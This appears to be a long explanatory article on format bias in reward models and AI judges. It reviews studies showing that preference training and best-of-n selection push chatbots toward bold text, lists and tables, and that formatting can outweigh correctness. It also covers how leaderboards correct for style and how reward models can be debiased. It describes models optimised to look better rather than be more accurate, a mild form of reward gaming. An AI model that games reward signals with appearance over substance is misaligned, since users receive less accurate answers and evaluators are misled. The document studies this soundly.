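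Nothing in this formula refers to accuracy or usefulness. Any feature that is more common among winners than losers can help to reduce the loss. To follow what happens to formatting, we can write the learned score as quality plus a bonus:

$$r = Q + bF$$

*Q* is the part of the score that reflects the quality of the content, *F* is the number of formatting features in the answer, and *b* is the bonus for each feature. The formula resembles the earlier one, but it describes a single answer rather than a chatbot's overall rating. A real reward model is a neural network that doesn't keep content and formatting separate.

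Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has an extra formatting feature. Their scores then differ only by the formatting bonus, *b*. If voters choose the formatted answer 57.4% of the time, the average loss is smallest when σ(*b*) is 0.574, which makes *b* about 0.3. The reward model learns the same bonus whether voters skimmed the answers or found the formatted one easier to use, though in the second case some or all of the bonus is justified.

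A bonus for formatting can also appear when voters don't care about it. If good answers tend to contain more bold text, and bold text is easier for the model to detect than a factual error, the model can lower its loss by treating bold as a sign of quality. It will then also give extra points to bad answers that contain bold text.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes *n* answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With a bonus of 0.3 per feature, four answers might score as follows:

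| Answer | Quality | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| With bold | 1.8 | 1 | 2.1 |
| With bold and a list | 1.6 | 2 | 2.2 |
| With bold, a list and a heading | 1.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

The answer with bold and a list wins, although the plain answer has the best content. The 0.2-point gap accurately reflects the voters' preferences, and means that they would choose the winner over the plain answer in about 55% of votes. But best-of-n sampling always picks the answer with the higher score, even when voters prefer it only narrowly.

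How much quality is lost depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose a chatbot's answers to one request have a standard deviation of 0.3 points in quality and two features in formatting, and the two vary independently. If each feature adds 0.3 points to the score, formatting moves the scores twice as much as quality does. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of five answers will have about two more features than average but will be only 0.16 points better in quality. Without the formatting bonus, it would be 0.35 points better.

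Unlike best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the chatbot's answers, training changes the chatbot itself. In a common form of direct preference optimization (DPO), the chatbot writes several answers to each request and the reward model ranks them. Training then makes the top answer more probable and the bottom one less probable. Iterative DPO repeats this with new answers from the updated chatbot. If answers with bold text and a list ranked highest in the last round, more of the new answers will have both, and the reward model can select the most formatted of those. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also uses the chatbot's own new answers but adjusts the chatbot directly to raise their scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which slows the drift toward heavier formatting but doesn't change the reward model's preference for it.

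### Format bias in the models of 2024

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) followed this process from preference data to finished chatbots in *From Lists to Emojis*. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, but its models date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not apply to current ones.

They began with existing datasets of comparisons. In people's votes from LMArena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Winners also more often contained bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative phrases such as "Sure". In another dataset, GPT-4 favored the same features, most of them more strongly than people did. It also favored emoji and links, but people didn't. These results are correlational, and the people and GPT-4 judged different answers.

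The researchers then tested the models by taking answers that contained a particular feature and removing only that feature. Each model compared the two versions of 200 answers per feature. A model that ignored the feature would favour the formatted version about half the time, and with 200 pairs, anything between 43% and 57% could be chance.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
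| Skywork-Critic (AI judge) | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Ties count as half a win. The figures for lists are doubtful for GPT-4 Turbo and Zephyr, because the paper's breakdown into wins, ties and losses implies 71% and 82%, respectively.

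Six of the seven models clearly favoured bold text, but two of them, FsfairX and OffsetBias, scored answers with emoji lower. Zhang and colleagues trace some of the differences to training data. FsfairX, for example, was trained on comparisons that showed little sign of a preference for emoji. ArmoRM, which combines separate scores for several qualities of an answer, was neutral on lists but favoured bold in 98% of pairs.

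Since only the formatting changed, this is evidence that formatting causes these models to give higher scores, but it doesn't show how much higher. When two answers are otherwise identical, the bolded one wins every comparison whether its bonus is 0.01 or 3. A win rate of 98% therefore means that a model consistently scores bolded answers higher, but the difference could still be too small to outweigh a factual error. A 50% win rate isn't necessarily the right target either, since bold can help readers.

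Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which formatting outweighed other differences. In the first, two answers correctly calculated that a 60-metre building casts a 148.51-metre shadow when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the answer with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold text to it. In the second case, which involved a question about the last word ever spoken, GPT-4 preferred the less substantial of two answers once it had bold labels and a numbered list, even though the reformatting had dropped a sentence. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such reversals happen.

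### A few hundred biased comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns a bias. They removed the comparisons containing bold text or lists from the UltraFeedback dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always preferred.

| Share of added pairs | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
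|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.70% is at most about 500. Even fewer pairs, about 100, were enough to raise the win rate of lists by 20 points.

The added pairs were an unusually strong training signal, however, because the two answers in each pair had the same content. The model could reduce its loss on them only by rewarding formatting, and no other comparisons in the dataset counteracted this. In real votes, formatted answers sometimes lose, and the winner usually differs from the loser in many other ways. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a format bias from very little data, but it doesn't show that 500 ordinary votes would have the same effect.

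The researchers next used these reward models in best-of-n sampling to choose among answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. With the reward model biased towards both bold and lists, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no added pairs. One round of DPO also made the chatbot's answers more formatted under every reward model, including the one without added pairs.

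Repeated training had a larger effect. Here the researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. It almost never used bold. They used the reward model biased towards both features.

| Chatbot | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval | School maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
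| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Three rounds of DPO used the same total number of requests as one round, so the extra formatting didn't come from more data. After the first round, which used a third of the requests, the three-round version was already about as biased as the single-round version. The later rounds added the extra formatting, because in each one the reward model chose among answers from a chatbot that was already using more formatting.

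AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length. Under iterative DPO, the AlpacaEval score more than tripled, while the maths score rose by less than four points and the coding score barely changed. This could mean that training made the answers look better without making them more accurate. But the evidence is ambiguous, because AlpacaEval includes many requests unrelated to maths or code, and the answers to those may really have improved. Some of the gain could also come from GPT-4's bias toward bold text, which the length adjustment doesn't remove.

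Formatting may increase even without the deliberate bias. Zhang and colleagues also report results for two chatbots that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models trained on larger collections of preferences. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any chatbot in the experiment. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in 7.9% of its answers and lists in 57.4%. Preference training raised formatting a lot in both cases, but which features increased seems to depend on the details of the training.

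### Plain correct answers and elaborate wrong ones

Developers usually check a reward model on benchmarks before relying on it, but those benchmarks can miss format bias. RewardBench, a widely used one, consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Zhang and colleagues found that only the better answer had bold text in 1.4% of pairs in the chat section and in less than 0.5% in the other sections. A reward model could strongly prefer bold text and still score well, because the preference would almost never affect the result.

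*RM-Bench* (2024), by Yantao Liu and colleagues, pairs a correct answer to each request with a subtly wrong one and includes each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In the hardest comparisons, style conflicts with correctness because the correct answer has the plainer style. For the rice question, the correct answer could be a plain "four days" and the wrong one a detailed answer with headings that gives the limit as **ten days**.

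Among nearly 40 reward models, even the leading ones averaged only 46.6% accuracy on these comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. In the formula *r* = *Q* + *bF*, the style bonus was often larger than the penalty for being wrong. However, the result can't be attributed to formatting alone, because "style" here includes extra detail as well as Markdown.

A later paper, Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), reports that its family of open reward models achieves leading results on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, and claims that the models resist stylistic biases, though this is the developers' own assessment. A model could also score highly on RM-Bench and still have a smaller bias. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for each formatting feature. It would still score a correct plain answer above a wrong one with two extra features, as long as the error lowered the score by more than 0.6 points.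 But it would choose the more formatted of two otherwise identical correct answers every time, and chatbots trained on its scores could still drift towards more formatting. Developers would need pairs of answers with identical content, like those of Zhang and colleagues, to detect this bias.

### How AI judges differ from people

Developers also use AI judges in place of voters to rank chatbots and to label training data. If these judges favor formatting more than people do, they add a bias that the original votes didn't contain.

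Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared the two on the same answers. They took 5,000 single-question battles from LMArena, where the voter's choice was known, and had six AI judges decide each one. Their model assumes that a judge's underlying score follows the human one, apart from deviations linked to measurable features of the answers:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma X$$

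*Z* is how strongly the judge or the voters favour one of the two answers, and *X* is the difference between the answers in a feature such as bold text, measured in standard deviations. For bold text, γ is zero if the judge favours it as much as people do, positive if the judge favours it more, and negative if the judge favours it less. This γ differs from the one in style control, which describes the voters' own preference, because here any preference people have for bold is already part of *Z*<sub>human</sub>.

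The researchers checked that the method recovers a known bias. They had GPT-4o-mini produce two sets of ratings, used one in place of human ratings, and lowered the other by 1 for each unit of bold and italic text. The estimated bias moved from −0.26 to −1.26, the expected change of −1.

For real votes, the coefficient for bold was positive for every judge:

| AI judge | All requests | Technical | Non-technical |
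|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Prometheus-v2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.01 |

For GPT-4.1, a coefficient of 0.25 means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text has about 28% higher odds of a favourable verdict than the human preference alone would predict. The coefficients can't be used to rank the judges, because each judge has its own scale. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, also has the largest coefficients for length and creativity, which may just mean that its scores are more spread out.

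The best guess from these data is that AI judges' extra preference for bold is similar for technical and non-technical requests, since the estimates for the two groups are about the same size. After a correction for the number of features tested, all six estimates in the first column are statistically significant, none of the technical ones is, and only GPT-4o-mini's non-technical estimate passes even a lenient test. Maia Polo and colleagues take the lack of significant technical estimates as a sign that judges and people differ mainly on subjective, non-technical requests. For bold, the table gives little support for that interpretation, because splitting the sample left fewer battles in each group, as the researchers acknowledge, which is enough to explain the loss of significance.

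The pattern doesn't extend to lists or headings. The coefficients were slightly negative for lists and close to zero for headings, and none was significant. AI judges may still favor lists, as the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo suggests, but apparently no more than LMArena's voters do.

Bold made no detectable difference on BigGen Bench, where people and AI judges score one answer at a time against detailed criteria. The six coefficients ranged from −0.08 to 0.01. Clear criteria may leave a judge less room to rely on appearance. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored answers separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, than in datasets based on a single overall preference. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the scoring instructions, since the answers and requests also differed. Even on BigGen Bench, four of the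 six judges gave significantly more weight to code blocks than people did.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 favours long answers more than people do, while Maia Polo and colleagues found that all their judges, including a version of GPT-4 that they tested separately, favoured them less than people did. The later finding is more convincing because people and judges saw the same answers and the analysis adjusts for other features. The analysis is still correlational, as the researchers point out, so the coefficients for bold don't prove that adding bold to an answer would change these judges' verdicts. The experiment with identical content does show this effect for GPT-4 Turbo, but not for the judges in this table.

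### Code explanations

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on choices that developers had made. The choices came from three settings, with about 500 examples each: automatic code completion, edits to existing code, and conversations with a chatbot.

The best judge in each setting matched the developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. Those figures exclude cases in which a judge's choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Atla Selene 1, the most accurate judge for chatbot conversations, matched the developers' choices in 67.4% of the cases where its choice stayed the same, but in only 24.4% of all cases. Two small reward models, whose scores don't depend on order, matched them 51.8% and 53.4% of the time.

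Developers don't fully agree with one another either. When the researchers asked other people to judge 30 of the chatbot conversations, the majority matched the original user's choice in 70% of them. With so few conversations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%, so it is hard to tell how far the AI judges are from the best possible result.

To find out what the disagreements were about, Mittal and colleagues had a language model compare each pair of answers on a list of qualities, then estimated how much weight developers and judges gave to each quality. In chatbot conversations, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. Judges also preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

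That seems to contradict the finding that people like length more than AI judges do, even on technical requests, but the two studies measure different things. A long answer may contain more code, which a developer might welcome, while a long explanation means more reading before the code. The finding about explanations also concerns what the text covers rather than how it looks, so it doesn't show that judges overvalue headings or bold in coding answers. But a chatbot trained on such judges' preferences would probably explain its code at more length than developers want, and longer explanations usually bring more formatting.

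### Formatting in newer versions of chatbots

If preference training amplifies formatting, we might expect newer chatbots to use more of it. Caoui's counts are consistent with this, since tables became more common in LMArena's answers between 2024 and mid-2025. But the arena had different models and requests by then, so the rise doesn't show that any particular chatbot changed.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, which tests automatic ways of describing how two models differ. In one case, they gave the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025 the same requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots.

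| Share of answers | Stable version | September 2025 preview |
|---|---|---|
| With a Markdown table | 0.7% | 13.9% |
| With equations in mathematical notation | 5.2% | 11.1% |

The preview also used more headings, while the stable version had a more conversational, narrative style. Both versions received the same requests, so the increase in tables reflects a change in the model. However, this comparison covers only one small model and one pair of versions, and Caoui found that table use differed widely between developers.

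Kempf and colleagues document the change in Gemini but don't examine its cause. It could have come from a reward model that scored tables highly, a new set of example answers, or a deliberate decision by Google to present comparisons as tables. Another of their cases shows how easily style can change for reasons unrelated to voters' preferences. A version of the open model Qwen 2.5 given extra training on risky financial advice wrote answers averaging 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The model most likely picked up the style of its training examples along with their content.

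Public evidence doesn't establish that preference training is why large commercial chatbots format their answers as they do. The evidence is much stronger for small open models. Lambert's comparison of Tülu 3's answers before and after preference training is a single example. The experiments on Llama 3 8B provide stronger evidence because the researchers knew the starting point and controlled the training. Preference training alone increased the use of bold text from fewer than one answer in 200 to more than one in four.

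## What happens when leaderboards correct for formatting

Leaderboard operators can use style control to estimate how a chatbot would rank without the part of its score associated with length and formatting. This can change a chatbot's rank a great deal. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the two versions of Compar:IA's live ranking of 112 models on 27 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and 1st with it.

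### How far models move

| Model on Compar:IA's live leaderboard | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Zilinskas and colleagues picked these five models as illustrations. Their research data cover 116 models, but they come from an earlier snapshot and leave out ties, so the ranks aren't comparable with the live ones. Correcting for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 15th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd. The full correction, which adds length and the language measures, moved 36 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, fell by 48. Since GPT-5.3 gained only 18 places from the formatting correction,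 sparse formatting can't be the whole reason for its low raw rank.

The ratings behind these ranks change much less. Formatting-corrected ratings correlate at 0.985 with the raw ones, and the correction changes which model is rated stronger in only 5.3% of battles. Ranks move further because many models are almost equally strong. On Compar:IA's scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in win odds, so the coefficient of 0.174 for bold equals about 30 points (0.174 × 400 / ln 10). The correction takes roughly that much from a model that usually uses one standard deviation more bold than its opponents.

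A difference of 30 points can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. In Scale AI's September 2025 ranking, which uses the same scale, five models were within about 15 points of one another, so the best of the five would beat the worst in only about 52% of votes.

### Two models that often left out Markdown

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown in Scale AI's application, and they ranked low. Scale AI tested each part of its correction separately. A model's rank on Showdown is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, so several models can share a rank.

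| Model | No correction | Markdown only | Length only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correcting for Markdown alone cut the number of models clearly ahead of o3 from eight to four. Adding the corrections for length and loading time returned o3 to 9th place. The Markdown correction also raised o4-mini's score markedly, but not enough to change its rank. It left Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, so that model lost the top position because of its long answers.

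The o3 case is a good argument for correcting for formatting. On Showdown, Scale AI showed voters the raw output and did not instruct the models to use Markdown. Caoui found that both models often used tables on LMArena. The models apparently formatted their answers very differently on the two sites, so their uncorrected ranks on Showdown may partly reflect Scale AI's setup. Someone who uses o3 through a different application, or asks it for headings, would not have the same problem.

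### Llama 4, Grok and Claude on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 after people were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and that Claude ranked lower than its users' experience suggested. When Li and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B came third.

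In a copy of the early-2025 ranking on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a preview of Grok-3 ranks 1st without style control and 3rd with it. When Arena extended the correction to emoji and tone in April 2025, Grok-3 fell again. Llama 4 Maverick Experimental, a special version of Meta's model, also fell, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose.

The corrections for length and tone probably lowered the rank of Meta's long-winded, chatty version of Llama 4 more than the correction for formatting, such as bold text and bullets, did. Length counted for far more than formatting or emoji in that regression, and tone mattered too. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although the figure doesn't account for which models wrote them.

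### Which ranking visitors see first

Compar:IA turns style control on by default, and Showdown's main ranking includes it. Arena's default is less clear. In 2024, its co-founder Angelopoulos was wary of making style control the default, but Arena had apparently done so by August 2025. In its *Leaderboard Changelog* for that month, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affects search answers differently. This exception makes little sense unless Arena's other leaderboards already used style control by default.

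Visitors to Arena's text leaderboard very probably see style-controlled ranks first, although Arena's *FAQ* confirms only that the company uses style control. The changelog goes back only to July 2025 and doesn't record when the main text leaderboard switched to style control. LLM Reference's *chatbot arena*, a third-party page, labels the style-controlled text ranking the "default view" in October 2026. A forum thread by andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*, provides another small clue. The user had noticed that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, and a maintainer added it, which suggests that the website was displaying the style-controlled version.

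Arena also releases its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction, so anyone can compare them. Visitors who look only at the first page see whichever version Arena has chosen.

### Do corrected rankings track ability better?

Many of these changes match the expectations of people who follow AI, who expected Claude to rank higher in 2024 and would expect GPT-5.3 to beat Mistral Medium. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence for the correction, because those expectations come from earlier reputations and other tests. The correction also leaves some odd results. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks above Gemini 3.1 Pro on Compar:IA's live leaderboard with or without style control, and the correction widens the gap from 10 places to 15. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Pro scores 154.90 and Flash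 scores 140.33.

For a more systematic test, they compared Compar:IA's rankings with the Epoch index and six individual benchmarks. The correlations in this table measure how similarly two rankings order the same models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Corrected for formatting | Fully corrected | Change from formatting correction (95% interval) |
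|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench (mixed subjects) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
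| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Correcting for formatting lowered the estimated correlation on all seven, but every interval includes zero. The seven results also aren't independent, because they all use the same Compar:IA votes and many of the same models. One oddly ranked model could therefore lower several correlations at once. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be from independent results. If seven independent results were each equally likely to rise or fall, they would all move in the same direction only once in 64 times.

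A successful correction would also be hard to detect with this test. In the earlier formula *R* = *Q* + *bF*, suppose that quality and formatting correlate at 0.30 and that voters also reward formatting for its own sake, with *b* at 0.42. The raw ratings would still correlate at 0.94 with quality, because most of the variation in ratings comes from quality. If the Epoch index is related to the ratings only through quality, a perfect correction would raise its correlation from 0.717 to just 0.76. That gain of about 0.04 lies inside the interval for the Epoch index, so the data are compatible with both a perfect correction and one that does slight harm.

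A larger bias would be easier to detect. If formatting were unrelated to quality and *b* were 0.75, a perfect correction would raise the correlation by about 0.18, well outside the interval. The result is therefore some evidence that voters' taste for formatting doesn't distort the ranking that much, unless style control removes only a small part of the distortion.

GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the models that moved most on the live leaderboard, also had no matching entry in the Epoch index. The comparison therefore can't show whether their new ranks better reflect their abilities.

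Benchmarks also measure something different from what Compar:IA's users ask for. The keyword sorting described earlier classed only about 7% of the votes as code and 1% as mathematics. A ranking could become a better guide to everyday help in French while predicting FrontierMath scores less well.

The full correction lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks, often by more than the formatting correction did, although those intervals also include zero. Length and vocabulary may reflect real ability, in which case removing them discards useful information. Or newer models may both score higher on benchmarks and write longer answers. Length would then help the raw ranking predict benchmark scores even if it didn't help readers, and a justified correction would still lower the correlation.

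Zilinskas and colleagues also compared Compar:IA's rankings with four from LMArena. Correcting for formatting raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. LMArena's rankings also come from votes, so closer agreement with them wouldn't show that a ranking measures accuracy.

### When a correction removes quality

Correcting for formatting is harder to defend than some other corrections, because a numbered list might be part of what makes an answer good. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression to correct for each effect. An answer is no better for being on the left of the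 screen, so removing that advantage can't remove quality.

If clearer answers also tend to use more bold, the regression attributes some of the effect of their clarity to bold. Suppose this accounts for 0.10 of the coefficient. A model that is consistently clearer, and therefore uses one standard deviation more bold, then loses about 17 points that it earned. On Showdown, five neighbouring models were separated by less than that.

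We can't tell from the votes how often this happens. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between how much a model formats its answers and how its rating changes under the correction. They note that this only confirms the adjustment works as designed. The ratings of models that format heavily would fall just as far even if their formatting were useful.

They therefore recommend that arenas publish the raw and corrected rankings side by side and state what the correction removes. If a model ranks 5th in both, the measured features have little effect on its position. A model that ranks 2nd in one and 28th in the other has a rank that depends mainly on the choice of method. They also want arenas to specify the corrections in advance, since an operator who tries many versions could choose one that puts the expected models on top.

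Publishing both rankings also serves readers with different needs. Someone who likes tidy answers and will use a chatbot as it comes may prefer the raw ranking because it includes that preference. Someone who plans to tell the model how to format its answers has more reason to look at the corrected one, as the o3 case suggests. But a leaderboard that publishes both still has to choose a default, and when a model's two ranks are very different, readers can't tell from them which is closer to its ability.

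### What each ranking rewards

When people see the raw ranking, a developer can gain from anything voters like, including formatting that helps nobody. Suppose adding one standard deviation of bold to every answer really does raise a model's odds of winning by 19%. The model would gain about 30 points in the raw ranking. It would gain nothing in a ranking corrected by the same amount, so the developer would do better to work on the content.

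That balance depends on an accurate coefficient. If only half of the link between bold and votes comes from the bold itself, and the rest from better content, the extra bold adds 15 points through votes but the correction subtracts 30. The developer could then climb the corrected ranking by removing bold, even where readers find it useful. An overestimated coefficient therefore encourages answers that are too plain, while the raw ranking may encourage overly elaborate ones.

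A correction also adjusts only for the features in the regression. Compar:IA's and Arena's regressions leave out tables, so a developer who replaced lists with tables could avoid the penalty and keep any appeal tables have to voters. Arena added tone and emoji to its correction in 2025 for a similar reason, after its team noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive.

Developers can select for an appealing style without planning to. Companies test unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and the feedback can influence which ones they release, according to the site's *FAQ*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing on Arena and selective reporting of the results, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers overfit to the leaderboard. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one with the best score will tend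 to pick the one with the most appealing style. If the leaderboard corrects scores for formatting, the choice will lean towards other features that appeal to voters but aren't in the regression.

Some leaderboard rules target this kind of selection more directly than style control does. After the dispute over Llama 4, LMArena changed its policies and added the ordinary version of the model, according to the statement that Willison reproduces. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena has marked its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Scale AI has promised not to share the votes behind its ranking with outside parties, and to wait at least 60 days before sharing similar data. That makes it harder for developers to train a model on current voters' tastes, in formatting or anything else.

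How strongly developers respond to these incentives is unknown. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that rankings may encourage more conspicuous formatting, but they can't measure this effect with their data. Publishing both rankings would help outsiders see the effect of style, though developers could still advertise whichever rank is better. On 27 July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have advertised GPT-5.3's first place in one Compar:IA ranking, and Mistral could have advertised Mistral Medium's second place in the other, even though Mistral Medium was 28th in the ranking that GPT-5.3 led.

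## How developers try to make formatting fit the answer

Style control changes a chatbot's rank without changing its answers. To change the answers, developers can stop the reward model from giving points for formatting, or give the chatbot rules about when to format. Users can also ask for the layout they want, though chatbots don't always produce it.

### Changing the comparisons a reward model learns from

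A reward model picks up format bias from comparisons that formatted answers tend to win, so one remedy is to delete those comparisons. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list, which was 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference between formatted and plain versions of the same answer, but its accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports that deleting formatted pairs substantially lowered RewardBench scores, and that it removed only part of the bias. The deleted pairs also held information about which content people prefer, and a reward model that sees no lists in training can't learn which lists are useful.

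Developers can instead add pairs of answers that differ only in formatting. In the earlier example, a reward model learns a 0.3-point bonus for formatting when formatted answers win 574 of 1,000 comparisons with equally good plain ones. If the developer adds 148 pairs with the same content and marks the plain version as the winner in each, formatted answers win 574 of 1,148 comparisons, exactly half, and the bonus disappears. With 400 added pairs, they win only 41%, and the model learns to subtract about 0.36 points for formatting. It will then always score a paragraph above a table with the same facts, even when the table is much easier to use. After enough training on these scores, a chatbot would stop using lists and tables, even where they are useful.

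*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this kind of correction by fine-tuning reward models on altered copies of answers. The reward models and AI judges it studied had preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. Fine-tuning cut the reward models' average disagreement with people's choices by 6.9 points and the gap between their leanings and people's by 10.6 points. Both figures are averages across several biases, including those toward vagueness and jargon, so they don't show how much the preference for structure fell.

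Correcting some biases can also make others worse. OffsetBias, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, is a version of FsfairX retrained to counter several biases, but not format bias. It favoured lists more often than FsfairX did, although it favoured bold text less often.

### Separating style from content

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and splitting the reward in two. Their method has four steps:

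1. The reward model gives each answer a quality score, *A*, and a format score, *D*.
2. Training adjusts both scores so that their sum predicts which answer people preferred, with the same loss as in an ordinary reward model.
3. A second loss uses *n*, the number of formatting features in each answer. It pushes *A* to be unrelated to *n* and *D* to rise with it.
4. After training, the developer discards *D* and scores answers by *A* alone.

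The second loss is

$$L_C = |\rho(A, n)| - \rho(D, n)$$

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of training answers. A coefficient, λ, sets how much this loss counts. (The paper's text says that the researchers evaluated the format score, but this must be a slip, since training makes that score favour formatting.)

Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, so many batches had none, and the correlation became unstable. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs that contained formatting and skipped the second loss in batches without any. In the table, a win rate of 50% again means no preference.

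| Reward model | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Split score for bold, λ = 0.1, no grouping | 56.0% | not reported | 76.1% |
| Split score for bold, λ = 0.2, no grouping | 53.5% | not reported | 72.7% |
| Split score for bold and lists, λ = 0.2, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

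With grouping, the split score almost eliminated both biases with no visible loss of accuracy. Without grouping, doubling λ brought the figure for bold slightly closer to 50% but lowered accuracy by more than three points, so a badly tuned penalty can do more harm than the bias it removes.

The accuracy column doesn't measure whether the corrected model can still detect when a table improves an answer. Zhang and colleagues removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, to keep format bias from affecting the result. That was reasonable for measuring judgement of content, but it also removed the cases in which formatting might have made an answer better.

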